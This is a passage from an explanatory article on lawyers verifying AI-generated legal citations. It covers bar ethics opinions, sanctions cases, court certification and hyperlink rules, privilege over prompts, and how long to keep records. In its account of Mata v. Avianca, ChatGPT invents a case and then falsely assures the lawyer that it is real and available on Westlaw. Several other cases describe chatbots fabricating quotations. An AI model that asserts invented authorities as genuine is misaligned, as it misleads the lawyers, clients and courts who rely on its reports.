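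The committee's other example is a lawyer who uses AI to summarize many long contracts. She does not have to read every contract if she first tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. Four months later, the Mississippi Bar's *Ethics Opinion No. 267* (2024) adopted the whole passage word for word and advised lawyers to "trust but verify".

The National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) argues that lawyers should distrust AI tools by default. Vendors keep changing their models and settings, so a good experience last week may not predict today's results. The ABA committee itself called these tools "a rapidly moving target" and cited Magesh and colleagues' error rates for legal research products. The main risk the article describes is that a lawyer who has never seen her research tool invent a case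 will relax her checking and file a fake citation.

The opinion does less to excuse that lawyer than the article suggests. In its discussion of candor, the committee separately tells lawyers to review AI output, including citations and analysis, before submitting it to a court. The sentence about legal tools is more harmful outside court, for example in a memo advising a client whether to stop paying rent, because no judge or opponent will check the memo and the client may act on it the same day.

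The criticism of the contract example is stronger, and simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose a lawyer reads 30 summaries chosen at random and finds no mistakes. The highest error rate *e* that she can't rule out with 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − e)^30 = 0.05, so e ≈ 0.095.

In a set of 1,000 contracts, about 95 wrong summaries would still be consistent with her test. To bring the limit down to 1%, she would need to read 299 summaries without finding an error. Even then, the result would apply only to similar contracts and to the version of the tool she tested. This may be enough to decide which contracts to read first, but hardly enough to promise a buyer that none contains a change-of-control clause.

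Nobody seems to have withdrawn the ABA's sentence, but later guidance puts less weight on it. Alabama's Formal Opinion 2026-01 tells lawyers to verify all AI-generated legal analysis and citations, according to the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026). The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* presents this as applying existing duties and cites Opinion 512 with approval. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved in October, include a guideline on supervising "Nonlawyers, Vendors, and Automated Systems". Lawyers remain responsible for work they delegate to an assistant, and the association evidently sees software the same way.

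### Has relying on a tool excused anyone?

One of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* tried to verify a case ChatGPT had supplied by asking ChatGPT whether it was real. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that it was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm.

A better test of the ABA's sentence is *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 insurance dispute in California. A lawyer produced an outline using Google Gemini and two products made for lawyers, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision. A second firm turned the outline into a brief, and nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. The special master, a private lawyer whom the court had appointed to handle disputes over evidence, ordered the firms to pay $31,100 despite the use of specialist products.

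*Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal decided in September 2025, comes closest to addressing whether a lawyer can rely on a clean check report. The lawyer wrote his own drafts, had ChatGPT improve them, and used other AI programs to check the results for errors. He then filed the briefs without reading them again. In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 case quotations were fabricated. The court fined him $10,000 and wrote that a lawyer must personally read and verify every citation in a filing, whatever its source.

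These cases don't show how a court would treat a careful lawyer with a good tool. The programs in *Noland* were apparently general-purpose chatbots, and an existence check against a proper database would have caught the fake cases in *Mata*. But a lawyer has a duty to read the authority no matter how good the tool is. With a better checker, she will have fewer errors in her filings and will still be responsible for those that remain.

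A high grounding score won't help a firm much either. In *LeTennier*, a New York appeal with 23 fake citations, counsel told the judges that 90% of the citations were accurate. The court was unimpressed, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. A firm that defended itself with a grounding score of 0.9 would be making much the same argument.

### Relying on another person

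Lawyers have always divided up their work, so it seems reasonable for one to rely on another's checking. Courts have accepted such reliance as a reason for leniency more often than as an excuse.

In the English case *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, a solicitor relied on research his client had done using AI. Of the 45 authorities cited, 18 didn't exist. In June 2025, the High Court decided the case together with *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* and held that lawyers who rely on other people's AI research must check it, as they would check a trainee's work. It referred the solicitor to his regulator.

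American courts often require an out-of-state lawyer to work with local counsel, a lawyer admitted to practice there who may sign papers that others wrote. Reason's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides* recounts a 2026 Mississippi case in which the court found that local counsel had acted as a "rubberstamp". The court disqualified them, fined them $1,000 each and referred them to the bar authorities. The two lawyers who drafted the filings paid $2,500 and $3,500.

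A federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more lenient later that year. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge found that all three lawyers on a brief had violated the rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. His late involvement may have helped him avoid a sanction, but the judge still found that he had violated the rules.

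Delegating the check to support staff is no safer, as the title of Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) indicates. If a trained person's cite-check can't replace the lawyer's, a program's probably shouldn't either.

One lawyer escaped sanctions. In 2023, Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, found three cases with Google Bard and passed them to the lawyer representing him, who thought they came from another attorney and cited them in a motion without checking. In March 2024, the federal judge in New York called this negligent, perhaps grossly so, but imposed no penalty because he found no bad faith. Courts in that circuit require bad faith for sanctions when the judge raises the problem himself. The judge in *Mata* applied the same standard and did find bad faith, largely because the lawyers stood by the cases after others had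 questioned them.

What a lawyer knew can therefore decide whether she is punished, and a checking tool leaves evidence of that.

### What courts now ask filers to certify, link or attach

Since June 15, 2026, anyone who signs a filing in Florida's state courts represents that the cited authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The Florida Supreme Court's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* apply whether or not the filer used AI, and they replace differing local orders on disclosing AI use.

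The Florida rule's clause on authorities is stricter than Rule 11 in one respect. It is not limited to what the signer knows and believes, unlike the Florida clause on whether the document has good grounds. Read literally, the clause on authorities means that a signer who trusted a mistaken database lookup has made a false representation. The judge can still consider the signer's good faith, since sanctions are optional and the signer has a right to be heard first.

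The wording is narrow in another respect. A brief could cite *Robers v. United States* with the right name, volume and page, but state the opposite of its holding. It is unclear whether that counts as "accurately cited", although the clause on good grounds would probably cover it. An existence check can satisfy much of what this certification requires, but very little of what Rule 11 requires.

The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) makes it policy not to require disclosure of AI use, because the duties of accuracy apply to every filing. Individual judges may adopt a model rule under which the signature certifies a careful review for fabricated material. In October, the state's courts also published a guide that tells lawyers to verify every citation and document the check, according to The Professions Cloud's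 *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026). The advice to document the check is more useful for traceability, since a signature identifies who vouches for the brief but not which pages that person read.

Other courts specify who or what must do the checking. Connecticut's judges require filers to independently verify AI-produced citations, authorities and evidence, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Checking them with the same chatbot would presumably not count. In November 2026, the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit made human review mandatory for filings that use AI (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*), so a clean report from software can't satisfy that requirement by itself.

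Some requirements concern the process of using AI. Yeary (2026) describes a rule in the Northern District of Texas that requires a brief to disclose the use of generative AI on its first page. A reader learns from this that AI was involved but not which sentences it wrote. A standing order by Kang, a federal judge, requires lawyers to keep records of all their prompts. Those records would help someone investigate the source of an error if the firm also kept the answers and the retrieved documents.

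Links and copies give the reader easier access to the source. In the National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025), the lawyer Oliver Roberts proposes that every citation in an electronic filing should link to an official source or a reputable database. A lawyer who tries to link an invented case should find nothing to link to. New York's Commercial Division has allowed its judges to require such links since 2020, but Law360's *Attys Split Over Mandatory Hyperlinks To Curb Fake AI Cases* reported that no court had formally adopted the broader proposal.

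Roberts concedes that the rule wouldn't stop lawyers from misdescribing real cases. His draft also generally exempts people who represent themselves, and they account for most of the cases in Charlotin's database. Daniel Ho of Stanford adds that many links would lead to expensive databases that some readers can't open. The draft also keeps the linked material out of the court record and excuses links that later stop working, so it would leave little lasting record. The First Circuit's local rule, quoted in TypeLaw's *A Guide to Citation Hyperlinking Requirements in State and Federal Courts*, already allows links only in addition to full citations.

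A copy of the cited decision solves the problems of access and dead links. Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 32.1(b) requires one when a party cites a federal decision that isn't in a publicly accessible database. Practice Source's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* (2026) recommends a similar rule for trial courts, and the National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could* proposes extending it to every cited case.

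A copy of an opinion can itself be fabricated. When the judge in *Mata* ordered the lawyers to produce the cases, they filed text that ChatGPT had written. Each copy therefore needs a link or a hash that connects it to an official source. Someone should also mark the supporting passage so that readers don't have to search the whole opinion for it.

Patty Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, has asked the federal judiciary's rulemakers to consider a nationwide version of the Florida amendment, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Urges Nationwide Rule to Curb Fake AI-generated Case Citations* (2026).

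### Do lawyers open the links?

Tyler Maulsby, an ethics lawyer who represented one of the *Mata* lawyers, doubts that links will help much. He told Law360 that most leading legal AI tools already provide them, and lawyers have still cited fake cases in filings, perhaps because they didn't follow the links.

Nobody seems to have measured how often practicing lawyers open the sources that an AI tool cites. The sanctions cases don't show the rate, because lawyers who open the source and correct the mistake never appear in them.

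In March 2025, the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults. When a Google results page included an AI summary, people clicked on a link inside the summary in only about 1% of visits. Most of those searches mattered far less than a court brief, so lawyers surely check sources more often, but nobody knows how much more.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants saw chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them random. They trusted the answers more with citations, even random ones. Those who opened the citations trusted the answers less, but some of them may have been suspicious to begin with, so checking didn't necessarily cause the lower trust. The effect of random citations is harder to dismiss, and it means a link can reassure people who never open it.

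Legal professionals can also miss fabricated authorities. The special master in *Lacey* wrote that the brief's authorities had persuaded or at least intrigued him, and he discovered that they didn't exist only when he looked them up to learn more. Nor can a firm count on opposing counsel to catch what its own tool missed. In *Noland*, opposing counsel had a strong incentive to look for mistakes but apparently learned of the fabricated quotations from the court, which refused to award them attorney fees partly for that reason.

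A green tick from a checker may well have the same effect as a citation, because a score gives the lawyer a reason not to read the source passage. This is an argument for designing the report around the passage, so that the page opens next to the assertion and she has to look at the words.

### Does checking cancel the time saved?

If a lawyer has to read every cited passage anyway, AI may save her little time. Joshua Yuvaraj of the University of Auckland makes this case in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025). He argues that language models have no reliable connection to the truth, while lawyers have overriding duties to be honest and not mislead the court. The more work a lawyer gives to AI, the more output she has to verify by hand, so he concludes that the net value will often be negligible.

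The Mississippi Bar starts from the same observation but draws the opposite conclusion. Its committee wrote that using a tool would be pointless if lawyers had to repeat all of its work by other methods, so the amount of checking must vary with the task. This is sensible for brainstorming, where a bad idea does little harm. For a court filing, the reasoning is backwards, because a tool's failure to save time doesn't reduce the lawyer's duty to the court.

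A better reply to Yuvaraj is that a careful lawyer reads the cases when she works by hand, too. Suppose a brief takes her ten hours without AI, including three to read the cited pages. With AI she needs one hour to produce and edit a draft and the same three hours to read, so she saves six. Yuvaraj could answer that checking someone else's sentences takes longer than writing from cases she has already read. She has to look at the surrounding pages, search for contrary authority and repair what is wrong. If this triples the reading time to nine hours, the saving disappears. (All of these figures are invented.)

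An experiment by Schwarcz and colleagues, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), supports the optimists. Law students completed six legal tasks using Vincent AI (a RAG tool), OpenAI's o1-preview or no AI. Both tools raised productivity significantly in five of the six tasks, by 38 to 115% with Vincent. Work done with Vincent contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI. This is good evidence against the claim that the gains are usually negligible. But the students had no client or judge to answer to, so they may have verified less than a lawyer should before signing. The experiment would have tested the paradox more directly if it had required every participant to open every source.

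A checking tool could save time in two ways, and only one is compatible with the duty to read. The other is to read only the passages the tool flags. In the earlier example, a brief has 40 citations, two of which give the wrong page. At five minutes per passage, reading all 40 takes three hours and 20 minutes, while reading the six or so that the tool flags takes about half an hour. The lawyer who reads only those saves nearly three hours but has a 64% chance of filing at least one wrong page number.

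The legitimate way to save time is to make each reading faster. If the tool finds the page, highlights the passage and shows it beside the assertion, each reading might take two minutes instead of five, and all 40 citations would take an hour and 20 minutes. Because such a tool shortens verification itself, Yuvaraj's paradox applies most strongly to tools that return only a verdict.

### When the report becomes evidence

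A record showing that a lawyer checked 40 citations, opened every cited page and corrected two of the citations would help her answer an accusation of carelessness. Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry, and the times and page numbers in the record would be evidence of hers. The record would be particularly useful if an error survived her checks.

In *Johnson v. Dunn*, decided in Alabama in 2025, evidence of good procedures helped a law firm avoid sanctions but did not protect its lawyers who had signed motions without checking the citations. One lawyer had added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without verifying them. The judge publicly reprimanded him and two colleagues who had signed, removed them from the case and referred them to the bar. She did not sanction their firm, Butler Snow, because it had made reasonable efforts to prevent such misconduct and had responded well when it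 occurred.

The same record can hurt a lawyer who ignored a warning. Several of the well-known cases turned out badly because of what the lawyers did after someone alerted them:

- In *Ayinde*, the council's lawyers wrote that they couldn't find several of the cited cases. The claimant's side treated these as minor citation errors that needed no explanation. The judge ordered the barrister and the law center that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each.
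- In *Lacey*, the special master asked about two citations. The lawyers removed those two and filed a revised brief that still contained at least half a dozen AI errors.
- In *LeTennier*, counsel cited many of the fake cases after learning of the problem.

An unopened flag from a tool could serve the same role as the letter in *Ayinde*. Rule 3.3 forbids *knowingly* false statements, and the Model Rules allow a court to infer knowledge from the circumstances. A flag alone doesn't prove knowledge, because even a good support check raises many false alarms. If only about one flag in five is right, a lawyer who dismisses a flag after reading the page has done nothing wrong. But if the log shows that a lawyer dismissed six flags in ten seconds, a judge could reasonably conclude that she preferred not to know whether they were right.

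This gives firms a reason not to run a check, or not to keep its results, but avoiding the check is a poor strategy. An existence lookup takes less than a minute, and a judge may well ask why a lawyer who knew the risk didn't run one. Firms are better protected if they record a short reason for each dismissed flag, such as "quotation found on page 351; the tool missed it because of brackets". The record should also list the citations the tool couldn't check, so that nobody later claims the tool approved them.

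### What the vendor is responsible for

A court can discipline the lawyer who signed the brief, but the company that sold her the software usually isn't a party to the case. Vendors commonly disclaim the accuracy of AI output in their contracts and limit their liability to customers. A firm that pays a sanction may therefore find it hard to recover the money from the vendor, especially if the contract required users to verify everything.

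Vendors are responsible for what they advertise. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission finalized an order against DoNotPay, which had marketed a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The company had to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. A company that advertises "hallucination-free" citations or a "full audit trail" takes a similar risk if it can't support the claim.

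The vendor and the lawyer should each be responsible for what they can know. Only the vendor knows which databases the tool searches, when the model last changed, and how often each version misses a wrong page or rejects a good one. A lawyer can't supervise a tool competently without that information, so a firm should buy a tool only if the vendor discloses it. Alabama's opinion also puts some of the burden on the buyer, since a lawyer who deploys a tool without basic due diligence on what it can get wrong "has not satisfied Rule 1.1". The lawyer also knows things the vendor doesn't, such as what the client's lease says, what the other side will argue, and whether the passage she is reading supports the sentence in the document she signs.

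## Who may see the record, and how long must it be kept?

In the invented Norland case, Ortiz's note that the court requires written notice is evidence that she was careful, but it would also help the landlord. It shows that the tenant's case may depend on whether the tenant gave written notice, and that the tenant's own lawyers had spotted the problem. The record also contains the client's question, passages from the client's files and the wording that Ortiz rejected.

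### Confidentiality, privilege and work product

Lawyers have a professional duty of confidentiality, which bars them from revealing information about a client's matter without permission. ABA Formal Opinion 512 applies this duty to what they type into an AI tool. But the duty alone won't block a demand for documents in discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents.

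Two legal protections can keep the record from an opponent. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that a party or its lawyer prepares for litigation. Courts distinguish fact work product, which an opponent can sometimes obtain by showing a substantial need, from opinion work product, which contains a lawyer's impressions and theories and which an opponent can almost never obtain. In the Norland record, the time at which Ortiz opened page 351 is closer to fact, and her reasons for changing the sentence are closer to opinion.

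Sharing a confidential communication with an outsider usually destroys attorney-client privilege. Work product generally loses its protection only if it is disclosed to an adversary or in a way that is likely to reach one. An AI vendor is an outsider but rarely an adversary, so a chat could lose privilege but keep work-product protection.

### Prompts that lawyers wrote

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their copyrighted works without permission. Their lawyers had tested ChatGPT before suing and used some of the results in the complaint. OpenAI asked for the rest, including the account settings and the tests that didn't help the plaintiffs.

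In June 2024, a magistrate judge (a federal judge who often handles discovery disputes) granted the request. He considered the material closer to fact than to opinion, and held that the plaintiffs had given up protection for all of it by using part of it. He also reasoned that OpenAI couldn't repeat the tests without the exact prompts and settings, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Uncharted Waters* (2025).

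The district judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, reversed the order that August. She held that the prompts were "queries crafted by counsel" and therefore opinion work product, as quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted* (2024). To obtain the undisclosed tests, OpenAI had to show that the lawyers' impressions were at issue in the case and that it had a compelling need for the tests, but it showed neither.

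In May 2025, a court in the same federal district took a similar view in *Concord v. Anthropic*. The plaintiffs had handed over every prompt and output they relied on. Anthropic wanted the rest as well, and the court said this would require a "sweeping subject-matter waiver", according to a report on Mondaq.

These are the most useful precedents for a law firm's research log, because lawyers wrote the prompts for a lawsuit and left the disputed ones out of it. But neither case involved a log of grounding checks. A court might treat a score or a database name as fact work product even if it protects the accompanying prompt.

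### Prompts that clients wrote

On February 10, 2026, two federal judges reached opposite results about people who had used chatbots to prepare their own cases.

In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Rakoff held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered reports that a defendant had used Claude to write about his possible defenses. FBI agents had seized about 31 of these documents when they searched the home of Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors. The reports weren't privileged because Claude isn't a lawyer and Heppner couldn't reasonably expect confidentiality, since Anthropic's privacy policy at the time allowed the company to train on users' chats and disclose them to third parties. Sending the reports to his lawyers afterwards didn't make them privileged. They weren't work product either, because his lawyers hadn't asked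 for them and the reports didn't reflect the lawyers' strategy.

Rakoff wrote that if counsel had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have functioned like a professional who assists a lawyer and whose communications can be privileged. But he also wrote that any privileged information Heppner had received from his lawyers lost its privilege when Heppner typed it into Claude.

In the other case, *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), Sohyon Warner was representing herself, and Gilbarco demanded all documents about her use of AI tools. Magistrate Judge Patti denied the request because the federal civil rule on work product protects material that a party prepares for litigation, even if that party has no lawyer. He found that Warner had not waived this protection, since chatbots are "tools, not persons" and she had not disclosed anything to an adversary.

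Part of the difference comes from the rules. Heppner's case was criminal, and Rakoff read the decisions of the appeals court above him as protecting lawyers' thinking, not that of clients acting alone. He openly disagreed with a broader 2021 decision from his own district. *Warner* is also weaker support than it first appears. Patti also found the demand late, irrelevant and disproportionate to the case, so he could have refused it without deciding whether the chats were work product.

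Most of the later rulings favor protection. In *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado magistrate judge held in March 2026 that work-product protection can cover a self-represented party's AI chats even though the vendor stores them. She still ordered him to name the tool, because he hadn't shown that the name would reveal his strategy, according to the *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026). The chats weren't directly at issue, as Reed Smith's *Think Before You Prompt* points out, so her comments on them carry less weight. A federal court in New Mexico still adopted her reasoning in April.

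Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) describes two state court rulings that followed in June. In *Tate Group*, a Texas judge protected the ChatGPT conversations of a company principal who had lawyers but wasn't one himself. His situation was close to Heppner's, but the Texas rule expressly covers material prepared by a party. The judge still ordered the company to disclose which discovery materials and work product it had shared with ChatGPT. In *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York court blocked the plaintiffs' subpoena to the AI provider for a self-represented defendant's prompts, uploads and outputs.

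A British tribunal took a much stricter view of confidentiality in November 2025. It wrote that putting client letters into an open tool such as ChatGPT places them "on the internet in the public domain" and waives privilege, according to Charlotin's *AI Privilege*, a database of such rulings. It considered closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot safe for tasks like summarizing. The description of ChatGPT is technically wrong, since private chats aren't published, but UK firms should take the warning seriously.

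All the American rulings come from trial courts, so other judges are free to disagree. Arnold & Porter's *Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege and Discovery* (2026) describes results for parties' own prompts as heavily dependent on the facts. A law firm has about the strongest facts available for claiming protection if its lawyers run the checks for a pending case and its contract bars the vendor from training on the data.

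### Expert witnesses and document searches

Work-product protection is much weaker for an expert who testifies, because the other side may test the expert's method. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon*, a pollution case in Connecticut, the expert was Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard. She testified that she had used AI "as a sieve", and her research assistant used GPT-4o to filter the documents she would review.

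In May 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the foundation to disclose any prompts that she or her team had used. According to Charlotin, the foundation could instead certify that a diligent search had found none, but it risked sanctions if this was untrue. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) describes the order as apparently the first of its kind from a federal court.

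The district judge upheld it in November. *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (Minerva26, 2026) reports that he added that the prompts were part of "the basis" for her opinions, which an expert's report has to disclose anyway. The foundation has until December 18 to comply. It had told its opponents that nobody stored the experimental prompts, so it may have little to hand over. An expert without those prompts can't show that the filter was fair, so experts have good reason to save every prompt from the start.

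Courts are less willing to examine how a party's lawyers searched for documents. After *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided in California in June, WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) concluded that judges still resist "discovery on discovery" unless something specific is missing from what a party produced. By the same reasoning, an opponent shouldn't get the log just because they wonder how a firm checked its citations, but they have a better argument if they have found a fabricated quotation.

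### When the court investigates the lawyer

A judge who finds a fabricated quotation may ask to see the lawyer's chat history. In *Miller v. Regions Bank*, the Alabama lawyer Gregory Harp filed a brief with four quotations that don't appear in the cited cases. He told the court that AI hadn't written a word of the brief, but he hadn't checked his ChatGPT history. On April 20, 2026, the judge ordered him to submit every conversation related to the case for private inspection.

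Harp cancelled his subscription three days later, collected a $5.27 refund and told the court that his account "has been deleted". In *Miller v. Regions Bank* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama inferred that the missing history would have shown that ChatGPT generated the quotations. The judge suspended Harp from practicing in that court for six months, removed him from the case and referred him to the state bar, according to eDiscovery Today's *Career-Altering Sanctions* (2026).

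The judge made clear that he could have punished the false quotations without any finding about AI. Deleting the chats made the penalty so severe. If Harp was telling the truth about the brief, the chats were also his best evidence.

Private inspection is a good compromise because the judge can look for the source of an error without revealing the client's secrets to the other side. A lawyer may want to produce the record herself, to show that she read the cited pages. The ABA's Model Rules allow her to reveal confidential information as far as she reasonably needs to defend herself. But producing the record also puts her thinking at issue, which is one of the conditions under which *Tremblay* would allow access to opinion work product. She is safer if she can hand over a list of pages and reading times that contains no strategy.

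### What the EU AI Act requires

The American cases concern who can see a record that already exists. The EU's AI Act requires some organizations to create and keep one, but only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk:

- Article 12 requires that the system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. Ojewale and colleagues describe the aim as letting regulators verify that it operated as intended.
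- Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the system, if the logs are under their control.

Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change these periods.

The high-risk category for the administration of justice covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. A tool that helps judges analyze their cases would normally fall within the category. A law firm's use of AI to draft a client's brief falls outside it, because the firm isn't acting for the court. The category could apply, however, if a partner sits as an arbitrator and uses a tool intended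 for that work to analyze the dispute. The firm could also have logging duties for another reason, such as using AI to screen job applicants.

The Act exempts a courthouse tool from its high-risk category if the tool performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and doesn't pose a significant risk. A program that only checks whether cited cases exist might qualify.

The duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments agreed that year postpone them to December 2, 2027 for this category. Even then, Article 12 won't require a link from each assertion to a passage. Its only detailed list of what to log covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. That list includes the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result, much as a good legal record would identify the passage and who read it.

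### What to keep after filing

Most law firms therefore have to choose their own policy. Suppose someone discovers a year after filing that a brief misstated a case. The table compares what each person who might investigate could learn under three policies.

| Who asks | The firm kept everything | The firm kept passages and sign-offs | The firm kept nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court: was the lawyer careful? | What she read, which warnings she dismissed and often how the error arose | What she read and when | Whether the case supports the brief, but not who checked it |
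| Client: was the advice sound? | Also which arguments the firm considered and rejected | Which passage the firm relied on for each assertion | Only what the brief, letters and bills contain |
| Insurer: when did the firm learn of the problem? | Possibly the date of the first warning | The date of the sign-off, but no earlier warnings | Little beyond the lawyer's own account |
| Regulator: did the firm protect client data and supervise its staff? | What went to the vendor and who approved the work | Who approved the work, but not what went to the vendor | Only policies and testimony |

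Keeping nothing is the worst choice for a careful lawyer, because she can no longer prove that she read the page, while anyone can still prove the error from the brief in the court's files. Keeping everything lets her answer the most questions, but it also gives hackers more to steal and opponents more to demand. In Europe, data-protection law also requires a firm to justify keeping personal data for longer than it needs.

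The middle policy is the best default, provided the reviewer writes her notes as if an opponent might read them. The notes can include "Page 351 requires written notice", which describes a public decision, but "Our client may not have given notice" belongs in a separate memo. The policy's weakness is that the firm can't find out how an error arose, since running the model again may give a different answer. A firm can reduce this problem by also keeping the prompts, retrieved passages and full outputs for a fixed period, perhaps until the time for an appeal has passed. It can keep the shorter record for as long as it keeps the client's file.

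A firm can delete the detailed material without breaking a hash chain. The log can contain only the hash of each prompt, while the prompt sits in a separate store. When the firm deletes the prompt, the hash remains and the chain still passes verification. But someone who suspects what a short prompt contained could hash that guess and compare the result with the logged hash. The software should therefore add a long random value to each prompt before hashing it, and delete that value along with the prompt.

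### Legal holds and vendors' settings

Once a firm has reason to expect a dispute in which its records will matter, it must impose a litigation hold, which suspends scheduled deletion of anything relevant. A hold can't restore what the firm already deleted under its ordinary schedule. When electronic records are lost, federal courts reserve their harshest penalties for parties who meant to deprive the other side of them. Harp deleted his account after a direct order, which left little doubt about his intent. For citation records, a letter from opposing counsel questioning a cited case is a sensible time to start the hold, if not earlier.

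The firm's litigation hold won't preserve history that the vendor keeps deleting, so someone has to turn off automatic deletion or export the history on the day the hold starts. Greenberg Traurig's *The New Litigation Metadata* advises that companies providing experts find out in advance whether a platform can preserve and export its history, and law firms need to know this too.

The vendor may also keep a copy after the firm has deleted its own. The subpoena in *Assini* failed, but another court might allow one. A litigation hold in someone else's lawsuit can also require the vendor to keep records the firm has deleted. For several months in 2025, a court hearing copyright claims against OpenAI required the company to preserve many users' deleted chats.

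Some court orders require the firm to use tools that allow deletion. In *Morgan*, the judge barred the parties from uploading confidential material to an AI tool unless the provider's contract prohibits training on it, limits disclosure and permits deletion, according to Charlotin. In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, a Kansas court barred open AI tools for all discovery material, confidential or not, partly because the data may be impossible to remove from a model afterwards, as Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery* explains.

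A detailed trace can violate such an order if it copies passages from the other side's confidential documents and the firm can't remove them when the case ends. The firm should therefore keep a list of the passages that came from those documents and store them where it can delete them separately. Such a list would also have answered the question in *Tate Group* about what the company had shared with ChatGPT.
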